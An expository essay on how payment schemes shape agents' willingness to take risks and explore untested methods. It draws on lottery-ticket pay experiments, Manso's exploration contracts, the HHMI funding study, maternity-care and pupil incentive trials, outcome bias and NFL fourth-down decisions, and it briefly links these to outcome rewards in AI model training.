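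Risk aversion makes no difference when only two payments are possible, because any agent who prefers more money to less will maximise the chance of the larger payment. Forethought raises this as a limitation of its training method, since a model that can only pass or fail has no risks to balance. It suggests letting the model bet on its own success, which a risk-neutral model would be more inclined to do than a risk-averse one.

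A principal who wants to neutralise the agent's caution can offer a single bonus, as with a target, but make the agent's chance of receiving it rise steadily with the result.

Suppose each unit of result earns a ticket, and each ticket gives a 1% chance of a single prize of 50. Safe earns ten tickets, or a 10% chance. Bold earns fifty tickets three times in ten, which makes 0.3 × 50% = 15% overall. If p is the overall chance of the prize, the agent's expected utility is

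u(no prize) + p·(u(prize) − u(no prize)).

Since p is proportional to the expected result, any agent who wants the prize prefers Bold. The principal doesn't need to know how cautious the agent is or how much they have saved.

Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, trace the procedure to a 1961 proposal by Cedric Smith. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf independently proposed it in 1979 and used it in practice. Experimenters adopted it because many economic theories assume that people are risk-neutral, and a test of such a theory is hard to interpret if the participants are risk-averse.

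The method requires less than full expected utility theory. The agent must prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, and must treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. An agent that distorts probabilities can meet both conditions if it combines them first. If it distorts Bold's 30% chance of success and the 50% chance of the prize separately, it may rank the strategies differently.

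Tickets cost the principal more than a well-fitted pay curve because they turn even Safe into a gamble for the agent. Safe's ten tickets cost the principal 5 on average, but the CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.1 values them at only 1.05. Rare successes are again a problem, because the agent's chance of winning the prize can't exceed 100%. If results could reach 5,000, each unit of result could add at most 0.02 percentage points to that chance.

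To penalize losses, the principal has to hand out tickets in advance and take some back after a loss. If the agent starts with thirty tickets, its chance of winning the prize is 30% after doing nothing, 40% with Safe, 45% with Bold and 24% with Harmful. This ranks the options by expected value, but the thirty tickets cost the principal 15 on average, as much as Bold brings in.

The principal also has to prevent resale. If the agent can sell each ticket before the draw for its average value of 0.5, the tickets amount to a constant 50% share, and the same CARA agent chooses Safe at that share.

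### Do lottery tickets work in the laboratory?

In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) had participants choose between lotteries and put values on them, paying one group in tickets and another directly in money. The group paid in tickets departed significantly further from risk-neutral behaviour, and the gap widened when participants had easy access to each option's expected value and a measure of its spread. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since participants paid in tickets needed to know only the expected value.

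Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, reached the opposite conclusion with a simple experiment designed to avoid relying on other assumptions about behaviour. Their participants were generally risk-averse when the prizes were money, and using lottery tickets as prizes instead produced a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when participants made several choices and were paid for only one. Many participants may still not have chosen by expected value, since a shift towards risk neutrality can fall short of it.

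Oechssler and Sofianos tested the method again on 119 people in Heidelberg, using two standard measures of risk attitude. Participants earned tokens, each worth a 1% chance of winning 5 euros, and rolled two ten-sided dice for the prize. They had read in the instructions that more tokens meant a better chance.

In one task, participants chose among four coin flips:

| Tokens for heads | Tokens for tails | Expected tokens |
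|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 52 | 28 | 40 |
| 72 | 16 | 44 |
| 84 | 0 | 42 |

Anyone who understood the scheme and wanted the prize should have picked the third option. Only 34% did, while 58% picked one of the two safer ones.

In the other task, participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid 40 or 32 tokens, and a riskier one, which paid 77 or 2. The chance of the higher amount rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, and the riskier lottery had the higher expected value from the fifth choice on. Of the 110 participants who switched between the lotteries no more than once, 17% switched at the fifth choice and 74% stayed with the safer lottery beyond that point. Only 11 people made the risk-neutral choice in both tasks.

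These results were similar to those of people playing directly for money. In five earlier studies at the same laboratory, which used the second task with money prizes, between 15% and 26% of participants made the risk-neutral choice. Oechssler and Sofianos found no significant difference between the pooled distribution of those choices and the distribution in their own study. The published version of the study, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), also reports that fewer than half of participants behaved as if risk-neutral.

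The stakes were very low. Choosing the first coin flip instead of the third reduced the chance of winning by six percentage points, which is worth 30 cents, and only if that task was the one that counted. But carelessness alone would not explain why most mistakes were on the cautious side. Participants may have been as cautious with tokens as they usually are with money. If employees did the same, paying them in tickets would complicate the pay scheme without making them more willing to try Bold.

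Oechssler and Sofianos point to a simpler method that seems to work better, which is to pay participants the average result of applying their choice many times. In a 2006 auction experiment by Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh, participants chose a bidding rule and received its average earnings over many auctions, for example 50. Their bids were much closer to those of a risk-neutral bidder. Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh paid participants the average of many draws from the lottery they had chosen, and most behaved as if they were risk-neutral.

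For the CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.1, being paid half of the average result from 50 independent attempts at Bold is worth 7.37, while being paid half of Safe's result is worth 5. The agent therefore chooses Bold, and it doesn't need to understand tickets or a curved pay scale to do so. This scheme suits a method that the agent can choose once and apply many times, such as a bidding rule or a trading strategy, but it can't help with a project that the agent will attempt only once.

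## Untested methods and early failure

In the examples so far, the agent has known each strategy's odds. Nobody knows the odds of an untested method, and a first attempt yields information as well as a result. A method can therefore be worth trying even if the first attempt has a lower expected value than the familiar alternative.

Suppose an agent works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. The known method succeeds 50% of the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 85% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 15% of the time. A first attempt at the new method therefore has a 43% chance of success (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15), which is worse than the known method. But a success raises the chance that the new method is good to 79%, which gives a second attempt a 70% chance of success. After a failure, a second attempt would have a 22% chance,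 so the agent should go back to the known method.

Trying the new method first lowers expected successes in the first period by 0.07. In the second period, it adds about 0.20 in the 43% of cases where the first attempt worked, or 0.0875 on average. The total is 1.0175 expected successes, compared with 1.00 for using the known method twice. The advantage is small because the agent has only one period left to use the discovery. With a third period, or a colleague who can copy a successful method in the second period, the advantage grows to at least 0.105.

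The agent's choice depends on which successes earn pay. The table shows the expected number of paid successes under three rules.

| Rule | Known method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for every success | 1.00 | 1.0175 |
| Equal pay, but dismissal after a first failure | 0.75 | 0.7325 |
| Pay for second-period successes only | 0.50 | 0.5875 |

If every success pays the same, a risk-neutral agent ranks the two plans as the principal does. The threat of dismissal reverses the agent's ranking, because the new method fails more often at first and a failure costs the agent the second period's pay. The agent would then need severance worth at least a quarter of the pay for a success, or the prospect of earning that much elsewhere, to choose the new method. If only second-period successes are paid, the agent loses nothing by failing early, and the new method's advantage is five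 times as large as under equal pay.

### The cheapest contract for exploration

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how pay affects this choice. In each period the agent can use the known method, try the new one or shirk, and the two methods may require different amounts of effort. The principal sees only successes and failures. Both parties are risk-neutral, pay can't fall below zero, and the principal commits at the start to a payment for every possible sequence of results. Manso looks for the cheapest contract under which the agent explores, which means trying the new method first and keeping it only if it works.

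This contract pays nothing for a first-period success. The known method is more likely to produce one, so rewarding early success would draw the agent away from exploring. Waiting to pay also gives the principal better evidence of what the agent did, since an agent who has found a good new method will probably succeed again. The contract pays for two successes in a row, and also for a success that follows a failure, so that the agent keeps working after a bad start.

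Suppose both methods in the example take effort worth 1 and an agent who shirks still succeeds a quarter of the time. Manso's formulas give a payment of 4 for a success after a failure and 7.66 for two successes, which costs the principal 3.46 on average. Paying 4 for every success would also get the agent to explore, at an average cost of 4.07. So ordinary pay for results works when the efforts are equal, and Manso's contract merely costs less.

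The difference becomes much larger if the new method takes effort worth 1.2. Exploring then takes an extra 0.286 in effort on average but adds only 0.0175 expected successes, so a flat rate must be at least 16.3 per success to make exploring worthwhile. That rate costs the principal an average of 16.6. Manso's contract raises the payment for two successes to 9.27 and costs an average of 3.95.

The cheapest contract sometimes pays for an early failure. Suppose the known method succeeds 60% of the time, and the new one either always works or never does, with a 45% chance that it works. Over two attempts, exploring yields 1.23 expected successes, against 1.20 for the known method. A first failure is 1.375 times as likely under the new method as under the known one, while two successes are only 1.25 times as likely, so failure is the stronger sign that the agent explored. If the agent would otherwise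 fall back on the known method, rewarding failure is the cheaper way to prevent that. Agents who shirk also fail often, so the principal must also raise the reward for two successes.

Rewards for failure are less widely useful than this suggests. In the example Manso graphs, the known method succeeds half the time, and the new one succeeds 30% of the time at first and 70% after a success. Exploring then yields 0.86 expected successes over the two periods, against 1.00 for the known method. The contract in the graphs is the cheapest way to get exploration, but a principal who cared only about those two periods wouldn't want it. Manso's conditions imply that if the known method succeeds half the time or less, a new method that calls for rewarding failure never yields more expected successes than the known one over two periods. It can still yield more over a longer period.

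### Promises, dismissal and feedback

The contract works only if the agent believes the principal will honour it. In the example with equal efforts, no series of one-period contracts gets the agent to explore. Once a first success has made the new method look good, a payment of 2.2 for another success is enough to keep the agent working. A principal who sets pay afresh each period would offer no more than that, so the reward for exploring would have to come in the first period. But a bonus for a first success would have to be at least 6 to stop the agent shirking, and anything above 3.7 makes the agent prefer the known method. A bonus for failure would encourage the agent to shirk.

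Manso finds that the overall effect of dismissal depends on the cost of the new method, because dismissal discourages both shirking and exploring. If that cost is high relative to the known method's, the agent is mainly tempted to play safe. The principal should then sometimes promise to keep an agent who fails, even if dismissing them after the failure would be cheaper. Manso gives academic tenure as an example.

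The agent also has to learn whether the first attempt succeeded. Two attempts at the new method without feedback yield 0.86 expected successes, because the agent can't go back to the known method if the first attempt fails.

It can be hard to convince people that failure is acceptable. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches, with a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team was trying to win acceptance from the rest of the bank, and might not get it if they failed too often.

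### A test with lemonade stands

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district, and said the manager had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location but needed a very different recipe, so participants who moved there without changing much else did worse than before.

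Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 144 participants to three contracts. Profits are in francs, the experiment's currency.

| Contract | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Participants at the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 | 82% | Over 80% | 111 |

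Participants on the fixed wage explored, but less carefully than the other two groups. They spent less time on each decision, and fewer of them kept a record of what they had tried.

More surprisingly, participants with the second contract, which paid them half of all profits, brought in the lowest profits. That pay is linear, so a risk-neutral participant should have wanted the highest total, just as a principal would. Risk aversion explains part of the result, since the more cautious participants in the group explored less and were less likely to find the school. But even the less cautious ones found it less often than participants with the late-pay contract. Ederer and Manso suggest that participants may also have been too pessimistic about what they would gain by exploring.

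Participants might have taken their contract as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both profit-sharing contracts and let a die roll decide which one applied. The gap remained. Of those who rolled the late-pay contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of the others.

Two further groups had the late-pay contract, but the experiment would end after ten periods if their profits by then were below 800 francs. One of these groups would receive 250 francs if the experiment ended early, a version of a golden parachute. Among participants who got past the tenth period, 65% of this group finished at the school, compared with only 45% of the group without the parachute. When Ederer and Manso included participants whose experiment ended early, by comparing locations after ten periods, the parachute's effect on finding the school was no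 longer statistically significant. It did increase exploration in the first ten periods, from 47% of choices to 59%.

Ederer and Manso note that the harm from dismissal depends on the threshold, which participants could reach without leaving the business district. A threshold they could reach only with the school's profits might have had the opposite effect, just as a high sales target favours Bold over Safe.

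### Scientists with longer to succeed

In 1980, the biologist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had strong data by the time the grant came up for renewal.

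*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison of two ways to fund biologists. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and reviewers often want preliminary results before they approve it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses people instead of projects. It usually appoints them for five years, lets them change direction, and continues their funding for two years if it doesn't renew the appointment. The first review is also lenient. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and a scientist's recent output predicted renewal only at the second.

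Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. The prizes were small enough that the winners still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. The researchers dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

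By one estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most-cited 1% in their field and year. HHMI scientists also changed topics more than the comparison group did. The two groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years, so a review after three years would have missed the difference.

HHMI scientists published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign of riskier research. But the total number of papers rose by about as much, so the share with so few citations may not have changed. The increase in highly cited papers is harder to explain by the larger number of papers alone.

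The study's main weakness is that HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the runners-up, and could match scientists only on observable traits such as earlier papers, funding and career stage. HHMI's judges may have recognised scientists who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI also gave its scientists larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. Even if the appointment caused the improvement, the study can't separate the effect of lenient early reviews from the effects of money, freedom and better feedback.

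Evidence from companies has a similar problem. *Dead Ends* (Sadler, 2017) lists studies that associate golden parachutes, slower-vesting stock options and tolerance for failure with more patents and more heavily cited ones. But companies that choose these policies may differ in other ways that affect innovation.

### Measuring too early or too late

When a principal measures results can matter as much as whether they measure them. In the lemonade experiment, ignoring profits from the first ten periods did more to help participants find the school than replacing profit-sharing with a fixed wage.

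Ignoring early results can also lead the agent to explore too much, because the agent no longer cares how much exploring loses at first. Suppose the new method in the earlier example has only a 30% chance of being good. Trying it first yields 0.91 expected successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 from the known method, so the principal would prefer the known method. But an agent who is paid nothing for the first period will explore, because exploring gives 0.55 expected paid successes and the known method gives only 0.50.

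In a second experiment by Ederer and Manso, the best time to start paying for results depended on the odds that the untested option would succeed. Thirty participants could prospect for gold in each of two periods. One mountain yielded 100 nuggets half the time, and a more costly one yielded 100 either every time or never. When the costly mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 participants tried it first if they received a tenth of only the second period's gold, and 9 did if they received a tenth of the gold from both periods. Based on these choices, a principal would expect to keep 91 nuggets with late pay and 87 with pay for both periods. When the chance was 5%, few participants tried the costly mountain under either contract. But late pay led more than half of all participants to stay at home in the first period, and the principal would expect to keep only 59 nuggets, compared with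 76 with pay for both periods.

Exploration also requires giving up on ideas that don't work, which is the focus of Sadler's model. An agent works on one idea at a time and can abandon it, but finding another takes a while. A large reward for success makes that delay worse for the agent, so an impatient agent may spend too long on an idea that probably won't work. In that case, lower rewards can speed up discovery, but if they are too low, the agent gives up on ideas too easily.

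In Sadler's model, when a principal hires an agent who could divert the research money to other uses, the best contract depends on which of them is more patient. If the agent is at least as patient as the principal, the principal should set a deadline and dismiss the agent if they haven't succeeded by then, even though this sometimes leaves the problem unsolved. If the principal is more patient, they should offer something like tenure.

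## Paying for the method instead of the result

When a principal pays for the method, an early failure doesn't reduce the agent's pay as long as the evaluator considers the method sound. The principal no longer has to decide when to measure results or how much the agent's pay should depend on luck, but the scheme depends entirely on the evaluator's judgement.

### What the evaluator has to get right

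Suppose a risk-neutral evaluator approves whichever strategy they think has the highest expected value. They approve Bold over Safe if they think its chance of success is above 0.2. The true chance is 0.3, so they can underestimate it by almost 0.1 and still make the right decision.

An evaluator who foresees the possible loss and puts Harmful's chance of success at q values it at 80·q − 30, so they prefer it to Safe only if q is above 0.5. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the threshold drops to 0.375. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the loss values Harmful at 50·q, just like Bold, and will approve it even if they know its exact chance of success.

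An evaluator whose estimates are normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns down Bold in favour of Safe 16% of the time. The evaluator approves Harmful only 2% of the time when the alternative is Safe, but 23% of the time when the alternative is doing nothing.

A good evaluator is most valuable when the agent is cautious. The CARA agent with a coefficient of 0.1 chooses Safe when paid half of the result, but will attempt Bold for any guaranteed fee that covers the effort. If that takes a fee of 3.5, the principal keeps 11.5 on average. Paying this agent for results would leave the principal with at most 6.5, from Safe. An evaluator who reliably recognises Bold is therefore worth up to 5 to the principal.

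An agent who earns the same fee for every approved method has no reason to mention Bold to an evaluator who hasn't heard of it. A higher fee for better methods solves this, but it also rewards exaggeration. An agent whose method works one time in ten can earn more by persuading the evaluator that it works three times in ten. Under a constant share of the result, the agent would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the method would still work only one time in ten.

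The timing of the evaluator's decision also matters. A risk-neutral agent who can earn a certain 3 from Safe will want about 3.57 for Bold if the agent must do the work first and then faces a 16% chance of rejection. Approving Bold before the work starts removes this risk.

### Principals who don't know the right method

Prendergast built a model to explain why pay might depend more on results in uncertain settings. He made everyone in it risk-neutral, so that the usual trade-off between risk and incentives couldn't affect the answer.

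The agent chooses one of several tasks and how hard to work on it. Output is the task's return plus the agent's effort. The agent knows every task's return, while the principal knows only the range of possible returns for each task. The agent also slightly prefers one task, and the principal doesn't know which. Measuring results costs more than monitoring effort.

A principal can get the agent to work the right amount by monitoring effort, but the agent may work on the wrong task. Paying for results also gets the agent to choose the best task. If two tasks look identical to the principal and their returns are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better one is expected to return σ/√π (about 0.56σ) more than the average task. Paying for results is worthwhile when this gain exceeds the extra cost of measuring them plus a small allowance for the agent's preference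 between tasks.

If measuring results costs 2 more than monitoring effort and the agent's preference is negligible, the principal should pay for results when σ is above 3.5. With three tasks to choose from, the threshold falls to 2.4, because the agent's knowledge is worth more. Prendergast concludes that complex jobs can favour paying for results, although other economists had argued that too many aspects of such jobs can't be measured.

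The principal has some intermediate options. If one task looks clearly worse than the others, the principal can rule it out, let the agent choose among the rest, and still pay for effort. The agent can also propose two tasks, the one they would enjoy most and the one best for the principal, and let the principal pick one at random. In the three-task example, this doubles the threshold to 4.7, but it works only because the agent doesn't care which other task goes on the list.

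The uncertainty in this model differs from Bold's variance because Prendergast's agent knows what each task will return before starting it, so their pay isn't risky. The model explains why a principal who can't recognise good methods would pay for results, but not how to get a cautious agent to accept seven failures in ten.

Prendergast collected studies of whether pay depends more on results in riskier settings. The table shows how many found a statistically significant relationship in each direction.

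| Setting | Stronger incentives with more risk | No clear relationship | Weaker incentives with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecropping | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Franchising | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A franchisee keeps most of the profit from a shop, while the manager of a company-owned shop has much weaker incentives. All eight studies Prendergast cites on monitoring costs found that franchising was more common where direct supervision was harder, for instance far from headquarters. Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study, which he also cites, found that companies were more likely to franchise when business was more uncertain. Among existing franchises, royalty rates had no statistically significant relationship with uncertainty. This fits Prendergast's view that uncertainty mainly affects who makes decisions.

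He also discusses rice and tobacco farmers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Tobacco yields were less predictable, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole harvest, which exposed them to all the risk. In a 1971 study, C. H. Hanumantha Rao attributed this to tobacco farmers having more decisions to make. They could change what they planted as prices changed, while land suited to rice was usually unsuitable for other crops.

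Another explanation, which Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini argued for in 2002, is that less cautious farmers choose riskier crops and also mind a fixed rent less. These differences in caution would produce the same pattern even if landowners knew exactly what each farmer should plant.

Prendergast's prediction can reverse if agents find it easier to manipulate results in uncertain settings. A surgeon whose pay depends on patients' survival may avoid the riskiest patients. Colleagues would probably notice a surgeon doing this with appendectomies, but not with experimental surgery, where nobody is sure which patients the surgeon should accept. A hospital might then do better to pay experimental surgeons for their methods, even though it knows less about what those methods should be.

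### Paying for guidelines or for health

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) compared paying for the method with paying for the result among private maternity-care providers in rural Karnataka, India. They randomly assigned providers to be paid for following World Health Organization guidelines, to be paid for their patients' health, or to receive no incentive pay, as a control group. All three groups received the guidelines. The analysis covers 135 providers, 44 of them in the control group.

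Providers in the guidelines group were paid for following guidelines in five areas of care. In childbirth care, for example, they received 750 rupees for each percentage point by which their adherence exceeded 65%. Providers in the health group received 850 rupees for each percentage point by which their patients' rate of heavy bleeding after birth fell below 35%. They could earn similar rewards for low rates of two other complications, and 15,000 rupees if no newborn died. Both contracts paid up to about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15% of a specialist's annual salary, and providers could not lose money under either. The researchers measured care and health by interviewing 2,895 new mothers.

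| | Paid for following guidelines | Paid for patients' health |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 38 | 53 |
| Change in rate of heavy bleeding, compared with control group | −8.4 percentage points | −7.4 percentage points |
| Average incentive payment | 13,850 rupees | 56,812 rupees |

The rate of heavy bleeding in the control group was 36.5%, so both contracts reduced it by more than a fifth. The difference between the two contracts was not statistically significant, but paying for health cost four times as much. Neither contract significantly changed the other health outcomes.

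Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect compensation for risk. They caution that they set the rates without knowing how providers would respond, so a less generous contract might have worked just as well.

The pay floor probably contributed too. The researchers interviewed about 21 mothers per provider, so the measured rates depended heavily on luck. A provider whose true rate of heavy bleeding stayed at 36.5% would sometimes have scored well below 35% by chance, which would have earned them about 2,900 rupees on average. At the state's newborn death rate of 2.5%, the same provider would have had nearly a 60% chance of earning the 15,000 rupees for no deaths. Together, these payments would have averaged over 11,000 rupees for a provider who changed nothing.

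Providers' qualifications seemed to matter more when pay depended on health. In that group, patients of providers with advanced training had rates of heavy bleeding 9 percentage points lower than patients of providers without it. Qualifications made no significant difference in the guidelines group. Paying for health also made highly trained providers 36 percentage points more likely to report trying new strategies than their counterparts in the control group. This is what Prendergast's model would suggest, since a doctor who knows more than the guidelines can use that knowledge only if the contract allows it. The published version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks* (2021), concludes more cautiously that highly qualified providers "may have performed better" when paid for health.

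Providers paid for health outcomes also appeared to shift effort away from newborn care. They gave mothers less advice about caring for their babies. Before the experiment, about a third of providers had named newborn deaths as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve. Providers paid for following guidelines didn't cut back on this advice, perhaps because they were paid for giving it whether or not it saved lives.

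Most of the improvement seems to have come from familiar methods. Both groups were about 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to stock drugs that reduce bleeding. The experiment therefore compares how well the contracts encouraged good practice, but provides little evidence on whether either would lead a provider to try something that usually fails.

### Paying pupils to read or to score well

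In *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2011) ran experiments with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago. In each city he randomly chose which participating schools would offer payments.

Second-graders in Dallas earned $2 for each book they read and passed a short quiz on, up to 20 books per semester. In New York, fourth- and seventh-graders earned money for their scores on ten tests, with a maximum of $25 or $50 per test. Ninth-graders in Chicago could earn $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in each of five subjects, every five weeks.

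None of the three schemes had a statistically significant effect on average scores in the separate achievement tests that Fryer used to compare them. In New York, scores didn't improve even on the tests pupils were paid for, and seventh-graders did slightly worse in the final paid mathematics test than pupils in the control schools. The exception was Dallas pupils who took their achievement tests in English, whose reading scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Scores fell by 0.12 among those who took the tests in Spanish, but this could have been due to chance.

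Fryer drew a stronger conclusion in an earlier version, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2010). He wrote that payments raised achievement when they rewarded inputs, such as reading, but not when they rewarded outputs, such as grades. That version included a fourth city, Washington, where middle-school pupils earned money for attendance, good behaviour and other measures that varied by school (Institute of Education Sciences, US Department of Education, 2010).

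By 2011, Fryer was presenting the comparison as speculative. Pupils in the three cities differed in age as well as in what they were paid for, and the experiments were too small to reliably detect effects below 0.15 standard deviations.

Fryer's most direct evidence for why paying for results might fail comes from interviews with twelve pupils in New York. After each test, researchers asked them how they could earn more on the next one. The pupils were excited about the money, but they talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking their answers. None of them mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. Pupils in Dallas, who were paid to read books, only had to know how to read one.

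Fryer considers three other explanations. Pupils may lack the self-control to work for a distant reward, they may need better teaching before extra effort helps, or they may think that test scores depend too much on luck. The last explanation fits the order of the estimated effects, which were largest for books (among English speakers), smaller for grades and smallest for tests. But it doesn't explain why pupils who knew that studying would help on average didn't study at all. Fryer tested the teaching explanation by comparing pupils with more and less effective teachers in New York, and found no consistent pattern.

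The manager in Armenia knows better than headquarters what to do in Prendergast's construction company, whereas the pupils in Fryer's schools knew less than the adults. Paying for results gives agents a reason to use knowledge they already have, but it doesn't give them the knowledge of which strategy is best.

### Answering for decisions or for results

People also change their behaviour when they expect to have to justify themselves, even if no money is involved. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must explain how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out.

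In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) asked participants to make predictions from several imperfect clues. Participants who had to justify their process were more likely to stick to a rule when they shouldn't have, while those accountable for outcomes were more likely to abandon it when they should have kept it. A principal who wants agents to try Bold might prefer the second mistake, but an agent who departs from normal practice too readily may also end up with something like Harmful.

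Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time, even though earlier researchers had mostly warned that focusing on outcomes worsens judgement. However, forecasters accountable for their process shared their knowledge more effectively.

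Forecasters are easier to judge by results than someone who attempts Bold once, because they make many predictions and their luck partly averages out. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a 30% chance, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.25, so the Brier score rewards honest estimates.

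A principal could use the same measure to choose an evaluator. Suppose one evaluator gives Bold and similar projects a 30% chance, another gives them 10%, and 30% is correct. The first evaluator would do better by an average of 0.04 per project, but chance would affect the scores so much that the principal would need about 84 independent projects before the expected gap was twice its standard error. Agents could still earn a guaranteed fee for using approved methods, while evaluators would be accountable for the accuracy of their own forecasts.

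### When evaluators see the result first

An evaluator who knows that a project failed may think worse of the decision to attempt it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this outcome bias in a 1988 paper, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one of their cases, a doctor recommends a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and extend his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when they read that the operation succeeded than when they read that the patient died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases.

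The pattern held across five studies, which also covered monetary gambles. After a good result, participants rated the decision-maker's thinking or competence more highly, or were more willing to let that person decide for them. Those who were asked generally agreed that they shouldn't consider the result.

This bias can turn method-based pay into a particularly discouraging form of outcome-based pay. Suppose the evaluator pays 3 for a sound decision but wrongly judges Bold unsound half the times it fails. Safe still pays 3, while Bold pays 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.95 on average. If both take effort worth 2, Bold is no longer worth attempting. The agent risks losing the fee if Bold fails and gains nothing extra if it succeeds, whereas a share of the result would at least pay five times as much for a successful Bold as for Safe.

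Evaluators are sometimes right to learn from a result, because a failure can reveal something new about a method. But a single failure of a method like Bold reveals very little. If an evaluator starts out thinking the method's success rate is equally likely to be 30% or 10%, then after one failure they should still think there is a 44% chance that it's 30%. The principal can avoid the bias by having the evaluator record a judgement before the result is known, or by asking someone who hasn't heard the result to assess the decision.

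### Fourth downs

American football coaches, whose employers judge them by results, seem to avoid the better gamble in a large set of decisions. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it hasn't succeeded after three, the coach usually has the team kick, either to score three points with a field goal or to push the opponent back with a punt. The coach can instead "go for it" and use the fourth attempt to try to gain the remaining yards. If the attempt succeeds, the team keeps the ball or scores a touchdown. If it fails, the opponent takes over the ball at that spot.

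In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), David Romer used games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons of the National Football League (NFL) to estimate the value of kicking and of going for it on fourth down. His data included 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, but teams kicked on 959 of them.

One of his examples is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line, early in the game. A field goal attempt is almost certain to score three points. Going for a touchdown, usually worth seven, succeeds about three times in seven, so the two choices average about the same number of points. Going for the touchdown is the better choice because a failed attempt leaves the opponent next to its own goal line, while after a field goal the opponent starts from a much better position.

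Risk aversion over the result of the game can't explain this. A game almost always ends in a win or a loss, so any coach who wants to win should choose whatever makes winning most likely, just as any agent who wants a lottery prize should collect as many tickets as possible. As in Go, maximising points isn't quite the same as maximising the chance of winning. Romer limited this problem by studying first-quarter decisions, when an extra point is worth about the same to either team.

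He may have overestimated the chances of success. Teams went for it so rarely that he had to estimate those chances from third downs, and defenders may play differently on fourth down. His averages also leave out some of what a coach knows about the players that day. But that knowledge should sometimes favour going for it and sometimes kicking, so it probably doesn't explain why teams kicked nine times in ten.

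Coaches may also expect more blame for a failed gamble than for a loss that follows a conventional decision. In November 2009, Bill Belichick's New England Patriots led Indianapolis by six points with just over two minutes left. Belichick went for it on fourth down deep in his own half instead of punting. The attempt failed, and Indianapolis scored and won by a point. Commentators criticised him heavily, although several analysts calculated that going for it had given his team a better chance of winning. Belichick had already won three championships with the Patriots and kept his job. A coach with a less secure position could reasonably have punted, even if he agreed with those calculations.

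The remaining explanation is that coaches didn't know the odds, which fits their later behaviour. According to league statistics, NFL teams went for it on fourth down roughly 500 times in the 2017 season and nearly 800 times in 2021, while the number of games rose by only 6%. Coaches were under the same pressure to win, but by then many teams employed analysts who calculated the best choice in advance.

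However, owners, journalists and fans had learned the odds too, and broadcasters had begun to show them during games. A coach who went for it and failed could now point to a calculation that many of his critics accepted. The increase could therefore mean that coaches became better informed, that their evaluators did, or both. If fear of blame was the main obstacle, coaches with secure jobs should have gone for it more often than equally well-informed coaches who were close to being fired, whereas job security should have made little difference if the main obstacle was ignorance.

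## What outcome rewards teach a model about risky strategies

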